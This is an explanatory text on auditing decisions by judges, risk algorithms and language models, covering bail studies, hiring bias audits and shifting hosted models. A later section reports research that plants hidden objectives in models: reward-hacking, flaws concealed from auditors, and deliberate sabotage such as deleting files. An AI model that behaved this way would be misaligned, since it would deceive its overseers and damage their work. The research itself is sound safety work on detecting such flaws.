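Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tie their measure to the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a policy can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a company's requirement that employees have a high-school diploma to be promoted. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job.

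The doctrine comes from statutes, not the Constitution, so it applies only in certain areas, including employment and housing. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull wrote in 2021 that it generally reached state and local courts through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Private individuals could not sue under those rules, so enforcement fell to the federal authorities. They thought unequal release rates among people with the same potential would probably be necessary to win a case, but perhaps not sufficient. Because enforcement depends heavily on the federal government's choices, their account is not a reliable guide to the law in 2026.

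Under the legal test Grossman and colleagues describe, a policy fails if it affects one group more than another and lacks a legitimate justification. Even a justified policy can fail if an equally effective alternative would produce less disparity. They argue that a judge who releases people based only on risk has a justification, so a measure that classifies this judge as biased doesn't match the law.

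They propose two other comparisons. One compares decisions by race among people with the same risk, as estimated from the records. The other checks whether a different rule would achieve the goal at least as well with less disparity. They tried both on about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with similar estimated risk. Some simulated rules found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps.

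Both comparisons depend on the risk estimates, so private information and selective labels are problems here too. Grossman and colleagues tested how much their risk-adjusted results would change if the estimates were wrong. They present the California results as an illustration of the methods, not as proof of unlawful conduct, and they note that there is dispute over whether police agencies are legally liable for disparate impact.

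## If a model finds mistakes, should it make the decisions?

An audit can show that a judge makes mistakes without showing that the model would decide better. The judge may make mistakes only in some kinds of cases, and in the others may be using information that the model lacks.

For example, a judge sees 400 defendants, and a missed court date is as bad as jailing someone who would have appeared. The model therefore jails anyone whose risk of missing court, estimated from their file, is above 50%. The judge is careless with the clearest cases, and at random jails 20 of the 100 defendants with a 10% risk and releases 30 of the 100 with an 80% risk. The other 200 have an estimated risk of 40%. Half of them have a relative in court and a true risk of 10%, while the other half have no relative there and a true risk of 70%. The judge notices the relatives, releases the first half and jails the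 second. The table counts missed court dates and needless detentions together.

| Risk according to the file | Defendants | Wrong decisions by the judge | Wrong decisions by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 26 | 10 |
| 40% | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| 80% | 100 | 38 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 104 | 110 |

An auditor would be right to report mistakes in the first and last rows, but replacing the judge with the model in every row would add six wrong decisions. Letting the model decide only the first and last rows would cut the total number of wrong decisions to 70. The Danish rule likewise left decisions in the middle range of risk to doctors.

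### New York: replacing judges on some cases or on all

Rambachan simulated both kinds of replacement for the busiest New York City judges. In the simulation, a released defendant who misses court causes a harm of 1, and a jailed defendant who would have appeared causes a harm of $u$. The average harm, scaled so that the two weights add up to one, is

$$\frac{P(\text{released, would miss court}) + u\,P(\text{jailed, would appear})}{1+u}.$$

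Less harm means higher welfare. The algorithmic rule jails people whose predicted risk is above a threshold that depends on $u$. If the predictions were exact, the best threshold would be $u/(1+u)$.

Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the data give only a range of possible welfare for the judge's decisions and another for the rule's. Rambachan compares the lowest value in each range, called worst-case welfare.

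The first simulation replaced judges who had failed the test for prediction mistakes, but only for defendants in the lowest and highest fifths of predicted risk, where the test had located their mistakes. Worst-case welfare was at least as high as under the judges' own decisions for every value of $u$, and 20% higher for some values.

The second simulation replaced the same judges for all defendants. This raised worst-case welfare for most values of $u$, but for values between 0.3 and 0.8 it either failed to raise it or lowered it, by up to 25% at some values. With exact predictions, those values would mean jailing people whose risk is above a threshold between 23% and 44%, which would not be an unusual policy. Full replacement could also lower worst-case welfare when the judges had passed the test.

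According to Rambachan, fully replacing judges with a rule corrects their mistakes at the extremes, imposes the policymaker's aims where the judges' differ, and discards the judges' private information. The losses occurred where the rule's release rate was closest to the judges' own. This suggests that at those values of $u$ the judges' aims were already close to the policymaker's, so replacing the judges gained little from the change in aims and lost their private information. At other values of $u$, some of the rule's advantage probably came from the change in aims, and judges told to release more people might have achieved part of it.

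The "never worse" result compares worst cases, and a better worst case doesn't guarantee a better result. In the rule's worst case, the people it releases from jail would have missed court, while in the judges' worst case, the people they jailed would have appeared. These can't both be true of the same defendants. Rambachan also chose the extremes after finding mistakes there in the same judges' cases, so the gain might be smaller in new cases. Rambachan and Ludwig call the comparison a thought exercise because judges would make the final decision in practice. They also note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, after the period they studied.

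### Judges who can override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied a court in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and it recommended jail for anyone with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Misconduct here means either missing court or being arrested for a new crime.

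An override may reflect only a different threshold, so the study compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For judge $j$, the measure is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have done so, the judge's way of choosing led to three extra cases of misconduct. A judge who ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, but is stricter or more lenient, scores zero.

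The 80 lowest-scoring defendants will include some whose outcomes are missing because the judge jailed them. Angelova and colleagues estimate the misconduct rate below each score cutoff by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did to estimate average risk. At low cutoffs the trend doesn't have to extend far, since some judges release almost everyone with a low score.

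After correction for chance variation, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

The comparison with random release is the less certain of the two. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, and the extrapolated rate for all defendants is 14.7%. These figures imply a rate of only about 9% for the 17% of defendants whom judges jailed. That would be surprising, because judges were much more likely to jail people with the highest risk score. But a standard error of one percentage point in the rate for all defendants becomes about six points in the rate for the jailed ones, so the jailed defendants may have been as risky as the released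 ones.

The comparison with the algorithm also depends on the extrapolation. With no assumption about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious extrapolation extends each trend only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumes the worst about the remaining defendants. The share is still 87% or more under that approach.

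Different aims are less likely to explain the result here than in New York, because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. When they analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

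### What marks out the better judges

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their advantage seems to be more than luck. When a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the second half was, on average, 0.69 points above it.

To find out what these judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges most likely to do worse than the algorithm with everyone else. The better group was loosely defined and included any judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of matching or beating the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this may be due to chance because the study checked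 many characteristics.

The better judges and the others used the recorded information in much the same way. The researchers trained models to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used, similar to Kleinberg and colleagues' "predicted judge". The two sets of predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than their predicted ones, while the other judges' were less accurate. In New York, departing from the predicted decisions did more harm than good overall, but in this study it helped some judges.

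Some of the differences between the weaker and better judges were in how they responded to facts that the algorithm didn't use. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts are weak indicators of risk. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that predicts misconduct. The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The better judges' release rate barely changed after such hearings.

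The better judges may have prevented misconduct as well as predicted it. Among defendants with similar scores, they were 9 percentage points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision. If treatment or supervision prevented misconduct, these judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at choosing whom to release. An algorithm that only ranked defendants would not reproduce that benefit.

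A court might want to let only the better judges override the algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to tell reliably how well an individual judge performs. Their study also has no judges working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether seeing the recommendation helped.

### A randomized trial of a risk score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that has such a comparison. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release a person without a deposit or require cash bail. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history, and the recommendation derived from it. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the main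 outcome is whether the person committed a new crime.

There are two kinds of error. A judge may release someone who then commits a new crime, which the records show. Or a judge may require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which they don't. But everyone who would stay out of trouble either receives a needless demand for bail or is released and stays out of trouble, so

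$$P(\text{needless bail}) = P(Y^*=0) - P(\text{released, no new crime}).$$

Here $Y^*$ is the outcome if the person is released without bail. Nobody knows $P(Y^*=0)$, but randomization makes it the same on average whether or not the judge sees the score, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's rate from the other's. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Judges who don't see the score release 600 people who commit no new crime, and judges who see it release 620. The score has then reduced the number of needless demands for bail by 20, even though the total number of such demands is unknown.

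This requires the score to affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it. It also requires that judges not apply what they learn from scored cases to unscored ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' responses to such an experiment could change the score's estimated effect on their decisions.

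Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but still went against it in roughly 30% of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect an improvement of two or three points.

The score alone didn't decide any defendant's case in the trial, so randomization can't show how well it would do on its own. The researchers calculated bounds instead. When the score recommended bail and the judge released the person, they could tell from the records whether bail would have been needless. They couldn't observe the corresponding outcome when the score recommended release and the judge imposed bail, but this was less common because the score was usually harsher than the judges. As with contraction, outcomes are known only for people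 the human decision-maker released.

The score alone would have led to substantially more needless demands for bail than judges working without it. The difference in releases followed by a new crime was generally not significant. Judges were clearly better only if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Someone with that view should release anyone whose risk of a new crime is below 64%. If the two errors are equally bad, the overall result is inconclusive, so the paper's statement that the score is less accurate than judges depends on the weight given to needless bail. The score was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100 of the badness of needless bail to that of a release followed by a new crime.

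The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide whether to require bail. It too would have required bail needlessly more often than the judges did. The test used one older model and a short list of facts, so we can infer little from it about what a current model could do with the full case file.

### Why the three studies give different answers

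The New York and Dane County studies both suggest that a model is most useful at the extremes. Under the best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found, judges would follow the score only for people with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. The estimated benefit was tiny, at 0.4 percentage points in the worst case, but the pattern resembles Rambachan's. The override study is less favourable to human judgment. It compares judges with the algorithm over all their cases and finds that most judges' overrides made decisions less accurate.

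| | New York | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Missing court | Missing court or a new arrest | A new crime |
| How strict the model is | Depends on the assumed costs | As strict as each judge | As strict as its recommendations |
| How the study handles missing outcomes | Bounds | Extrapolation | Cancellation for judges with and without the score, bounds for the score alone |
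| Model alone, compared with judges | Better or worse, depending on costs | Better than about 90% of judges | More needless bail |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the second row. The override study measures who ranks defendants better, after removing any difference in strictness. The Dane County analysis tests a fixed set of recommendations that are stricter than the judges' decisions. If the court raised the score at which the tool recommends bail, the tool would recommend it needlessly in fewer cases and might do as well as the judges or better, but the published comparison doesn't test this.

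Strictness also explains why giving more weight to needless bail or detention has opposite effects in the two cases. In Dane County, the score looks worse as needless bail is weighted more heavily, because its recommendations don't change. Rambachan's rule becomes more lenient as needless detention is weighted more heavily, so it does badly only in a middle range of weights, where it is about as lenient as the judges.

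The mid-Atlantic judges also had little chance to learn anything from the defendant, because they usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. New York judges met defendants in the courtroom. This difference could explain why replacing judges entirely looks more promising in the mid-Atlantic city, but none of the studies varied how much judges could see.

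A second trial of the same score shows that how judges compare with the score depends heavily on the place. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from documents without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the score. They required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they didn't see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Bounds like those from Dane County would be far less informative in Utah, because about half of all cases were disagreements of this kind, in which the outcome on release can't be observed. The researchers instead obtained everything the judges had read, including the police officers' statements, so they could compare people whose files looked the same to the judge.

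Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They note that a tool may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. They also warn that a comparison may depend on the particular tool tested. For instance, Kleinberg and colleagues' large simulated gains came from a model built for research, while Dane County used a simple points system. But the tool can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-Atlantic algorithm was also a points system, and replacing it with a more sophisticated model raised the share of judges who did worse only from 90% to 95%.

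Imai and colleagues also point out that risk alone doesn't show whether bail would prevent a crime. Suppose two groups of defendants both have a 60% risk of a new crime if released without bail. Cash bail would cut the risk to 20% in one group and leave it at 60% in the other. Both groups would get the same risk score, and the Dane County measure counts bail as the right decision for anyone who would otherwise commit a crime. A model that predicted risk perfectly could therefore still wrongly recommend bail for the second group, where it would prevent nothing.

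## What changes when the decision-maker being checked is an AI system?

An AI system is in one respect much easier to audit than a person, because its operator can store the input it decides from. Nobody can recover everything a judge noticed in the courtroom, but if the auditor has the AI system's whole input, the system has no private information about the case. The auditor can also submit the same case again with one detail changed, which wouldn't work with a judge who remembers the first hearing.

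The stored input must be complete, though. A system that searches the web or keeps notes from earlier conversations may have information that isn't in the applicant's file, so the auditor has to store that information too or turn off the search and notes.

### Changing one detail and asking again

A paired-input audit gives a system two versions of a case that differ only in a trait such as race, and compares the decisions. Social scientists have run such tests on people, called correspondence experiments, for at least fifty years, for example by sending employers job applications under different names.

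In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied the method to language models that rate job applicants. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a recorded interview, and turned them into text. A model then rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

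The researchers first compared how often each group reached a given rating, which is the kind of audit New York City requires of employers who use automated hiring tools. With a pass mark of 5, GPT-3.5 passed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but with a pass mark of 4, it passed white applicants more often. Like any benchmark test, this comparison couldn't show whether the model treated equally good applications differently, because the groups may have differed in experience or in how well they interviewed.

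Gaebler and colleagues therefore made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities chosen at random, and removed details such as a mention of a husband. The models' guesses of each applicant's race and gender usually matched the intended race and gender.

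The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above white ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports the same pattern and suggests that it comes from developers' efforts to train out bias, though it doesn't test this. The gaps were a few percentage points in hiring rates, according to the study's supplement, which covers eleven models. Other studies found gaps in the opposite direction, so a result for one task and one set of applicants may not hold for another. The models in the 2025 study are now old, but the method works on any model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used it on fourteen models, with 24,024 pairs of Black and white résumés for each.

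Testing many applications matters because a language model may rate the same one differently each time. In Gaebler and colleagues' preliminary tests, repeated ratings of one applicant varied by about half a point. If that is the standard deviation, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a one-point gap between two versions of a single application could easily be due to chance. Averaging the differences over 801 pairs reduces the standard error to $0.7/\sqrt{801} \approx 0.025$, which is small enough to detect an average gap of a tenth of a point.

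### Flagging a single decision

An average doesn't tell a rejected applicant whether race or sex changed the decision in their own case. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method that does. The auditor lists the protected traits and any close stand-ins for them, sets them all to the values of the advantaged group, and asks the system for a new score. If $s(x)$ is the original score and $x'$ is the altered application, the shift is

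$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x').$$

The method flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

Suppose a system gives every applicant 50 points, adds 4 for each year of experience, and subtracts 5 for being a woman and 10 for a career break. The pass mark is 60. A woman with three years' experience and no break scores 57 and fails, but a man with the same record would score 62 and pass. A model that flags her rejection as biased is correct, because her sex decided the outcome.

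Another woman has four years' experience and took a break to look after a child. She scores 51 and would score 56 as a man, so she fails either way and the method raises no flag. Without the deductions for her sex and the break, she would have scored 66. If women take most career breaks, the deduction for breaks will keep many of them out, but an auditor who didn't list career breaks as a stand-in for sex won't detect this effect.

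A flag is therefore sound for the listed traits, because the system gave the opposite decision when they changed. If the scores vary from run to run, the auditor has to repeat both versions to be sure. A system that isn't flagged may still respond to traits that the auditor left out. The auditor also has to decide beforehand whether a career break is a fair measure of experience or a stand-in for sex, because running the system again can't settle that. Rambachan's test similarly needs an assumption about which facts may affect a judge's aims.

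Barach tried the method on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. Barach trained a simple scoring model on these records, including sex, race and age, and then audited it. Changing the listed traits reversed 8.0% of the model's decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejection to acceptance, so in most of the flagged cases the traits had helped the applicant.

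When one reversed decision was compared with one that stayed the same, the reversed one had the larger shift about 96% of the time. Barach defined a biased decision as one that the re-scoring reversed, so this figure shows only that large shifts usually cross the pass mark and is not a detection rate for discrimination.

After Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the 80% that American regulators use as a warning level. The rest of the gap came from differences in education, working hours and type of employer, which the audit had treated as legitimate qualifications.

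In Gaebler and colleagues' hiring data, removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender barely changed the differences between groups in GPT-3.5's ratings. A separate model could still predict both traits from what was left. An applicant's earlier jobs or dialect can reveal these traits. A system that ignored names but penalised a dialect would pass an audit that changed only the names.

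### Repeating a decision does not reveal its consequences

Running a bail algorithm repeatedly on the same defendant doesn't reveal whether that defendant would have come to court if released. Selective labels are therefore as much of a problem for auditing an algorithm as for auditing a judge. If race isn't among the algorithm's inputs, a paired-input audit will show no effect of race, because two defendants who differ only in race get the same score.

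Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, 2021) measured such an algorithm's disparate impact instead. They trained a model on released defendants in New York City, without using race or gender as inputs, and had it recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the same share as the judges released. They then applied the measure they had developed for judges, which compares the release rates of white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

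For a judge, the only unknown is each group's average risk, $\mu_g$. An algorithm adds a second unknown, $\rho_g$, the share of the group that the algorithm would release and that would then commit misconduct. Court records provide this share for a judge because they show which of the people the judge released committed misconduct. But some of the people the algorithm would release were jailed before trial, so the records can't show whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

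The researchers estimated $\rho_g$ the same way they had estimated average risk, by extending a trend across 268 judges to a release rate of 100%. For each judge, they calculated the share of released defendants who both had a recommendation for release and committed misconduct.

The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the raw gap. A simpler model, resembling a widely used risk score, had a gap of 6.7 points. The researchers' most conservative estimate of the gap in New York judges' decisions was 4.2 points, so following the algorithm might have widened the disparity.

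Most of the measured disparity comes from leniency towards white defendants who would commit misconduct, meaning they would miss court or face a new arrest. The estimates of $\mu$ and $\rho$ were 0.346 and 0.226 for white defendants, so the algorithm would release $0.226/0.346$, or 65%, of those who would commit misconduct. For Black defendants the estimates were 0.436 and 0.213, so it would release 49%. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial difference in release rates was too small to distinguish from zero.

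The algorithm used the same cutoff for everyone, so Grossman and colleagues' objection to the measure applies here too, and part of the gap may reflect only the groups' different distributions of risk. Still, the result shows that leaving race out of the inputs does not guarantee equal release rates among people who would behave alike.

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap from released defendants alone, ignoring the missing outcomes. That estimate was 1.2 points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The missing outcomes may have mattered little because New York's judges released most people. Missing outcomes could matter more in places like the four Utah counties, where judges often required cash bail.

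### An audit can go out of date

Many organisations use language models that a provider hosts and can alter or withdraw. In New York City, an audit of a hiring tool can serve as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit stays accurate that long.

The models in this study decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founder's name and university varied, while the business proposal and wording stayed the same. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. By then the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which referred to a fixed, dated version.

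Even so, GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences had changed ($p = 0.005$ when all nine effects were tested together). Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. It's less certain which effects changed, because none of the nine changes was significant on its own once Facchini allowed for multiple comparisons and the small number of names. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and detected no further change in GPT-4.1, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities had risen from 0.71 to 0.88 in that time.

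The general bias persisted across model versions, but its form could change enough to make old measurements misleading. All sixteen runs, covering models from five providers, favoured founders from elite universities. (Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, only that an auditor could have measured it.) DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who relied on a report about the 2025 model would check the amounts and miss most of the 2026 model's bias.

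Providers' stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, the provider had promised six months and gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one of its Gemini models to a newer model while keeping the old name. Facchini recommends recording which model version produced each response and doing a new audit whenever the model changes. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model avoids the problem because it decides when the model changes.

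The evidence that a model changed while its name stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that models become unavailable. It comes mainly from GPT-4.1, and Facchini's 2025 records don't include the provider's label for the model that answered.

### When the AI describes how it reached its answer

AI systems often describe their own procedure, listing the sources they consulted and the checks they made. This description may not match what the system did. The reader is increasingly an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output, and an impressive description could lead the judge to miss mistakes.

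*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five LLM judges and 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as good food at a low price. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the judge always had a customer review that revealed the fault. The researchers varied only the account that came with the recommendation and whether each review had a label naming its restaurant.

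The table shows the results without labels, averaged over the five judges.

| Account given to the LLM judge | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Short summary of steps | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Detailed check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| The same, plus a claim to have re-checked one requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% |

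The detailed accounts didn't make the judges miss errors. They made them reject more correct answers. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the judges had become worse at telling good answers from bad ones, but a different calculation shows otherwise. Let $H$ be the share of errors the judge catches and $F$ the share of correct answers it rejects. If $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

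$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big].$$

The first quantity, $d'$, measures the ability to tell errors from correct answers. The second, $c$, measures how much evidence the judge needs before it objects, so a lower value means it objects more readily. Between no account and the longest one, $d'$ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, while $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the judges objected more readily without becoming less able to identify errors. Requiring more evidence for an objection would address that, but training a better judge wouldn't.

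In 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, a detailed account leads to about 7 more errors caught and 105 more correct answers rejected. These extra objections are worthwhile only if missing an error is at least fifteen times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. They also mean that an auditor could report more faults in one AI system than in another merely because the first writes longer accounts.

Labelling the reviews helped a great deal. Without labels, about 60% of the wrongful rejections cited difficulty telling which restaurant a review described, and labels eliminated this complaint. But in three of the five judges, wrongful rejections still rose as the accounts grew longer. Qwen3-Next-80B did worst, rejecting 65% of correct answers with labels and the longest account, and 96% without labels. Its average stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected an answer (94 out of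 100) as when it rightly accepted one (95). The accounts barely affected the other two judges, both Claude Opus models.

The finding that accounts don't hide errors applies only to obvious errors. The judges caught nearly all of these from the start, so the experiment couldn't have detected an improvement. It didn't test errors that take searching to find, or errors that the judge and the system under audit both make.

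### Planting a flaw to see whether an audit finds it

Chen, Zheng and colleagues could calculate these rates because they had inserted the errors themselves. Similarly, researchers train models to have a particular flaw, then ask auditors who haven't been told what it is to find it. They can check the auditors' answers against the known flaw, whereas audits of people usually lack such ground truth.

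Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers. Three of four teams of human investigators worked out what was wrong with it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same task to an automated investigator, a language model that could question the model and examine its internal workings. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

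Researchers can learn little about flaws in general from a single planted flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models with 14 flaws, such as flattering users, promoting themselves or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit the flaw when asked, because a real model might hide one from its auditors. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

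The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Some tools lowered it. One altered the suspect model's internal activity and was meant to make it more honest, but it led models to report faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

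The way the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the tools. They trained some models on documents describing the flaw and others on example conversations that showed it. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better on both.

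All 56 models had a planted flaw, so these rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that included sound models, run at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Three of the five models would openly sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, and two would not. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human researcher then had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by coin toss.

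The agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and had usually scored those conversations correctly, but averaging hid this evidence among thousands of conversations, many of which showed erratic misbehaviour of other kinds. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In this respect the test was harder than a real audit might be, because even the two sound models behaved worse than the Claude models the company had released. If the saboteurs had been compared with one of those released models, the average scores would have exposed all three.

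In other respects, planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread throughout it. Researchers also plant flaws that they can describe in a sentence, so the investigator has something definite to guess. A natural flaw has no such ready description, and it may appear only in situations that the auditor didn't think to create. Audit conversations also still differ noticeably from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it is to tell the two apart. Giving the auditing agent instructions, tools and code from real use raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

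An auditor's estimate of how many flaws a model has depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Suppose an audit of a new model finds six flaws. If audits find 58% of natural flaws, the model probably has about ten, and the audit missed about four. If they find only 22%, the model probably has about 27, and the audit missed about 21. Tests on planted flaws can't show which rate is closer to the truth for a model whose flaws arose naturally.

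## How far can one model check another when both make the same errors?

In the tests with planted flaws, the investigator did not share the flaw it was looking for. An auditor outside the laboratory cannot assume this, because language models learn from much the same text. The LLM judge may therefore accept the same false claims as the model under audit.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement: two models both accept the same false claim, so neither raises an objection. They study the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same fixed list of claims. Let $p_1$ be the share of false claims that the first model accepts and $p_2$ the share that the second accepts. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if one model's errors reveal nothing about the other's and positive if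 they tend to fall on the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept is then

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%, or 5 of every 1,000 false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both accept about 2.5%. If the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, both accept 5%, or 50 of every 1,000, which is the maximum possible. The weaker model would therefore catch 45 of the better model's 50 errors in the independent case, but none when it makes all the same errors.

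The verdicts alone don't show where in this range a pair of models lies. If two models both accept the same 800 of 1,000 claims, all 800 may be true or 50 may be false, and the auditor sees the same verdicts either way. As with selective labels, more records of the same kind don't help. Some statistical methods estimate error rates from agreement alone, but they typically assume that models err independently given the true answer, so they tend to count a shared error as a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues tried using one such method to set an upper limit on the rate of false agreement, but on a set of claims about film reviews, the true rate exceeded that limit for most pairs of models.

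### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement would occur even without shared training, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and because a mistake in the answer key causes models that answer correctly to be marked wrong for the same answer. But a checker that picks the same wrong option as the model it is checking will still miss the error.

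More accurate models had more similar errors. In the first collection, the study's regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would share a wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. In the second collection, the increases were about 5 points for accuracy, 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared architecture.

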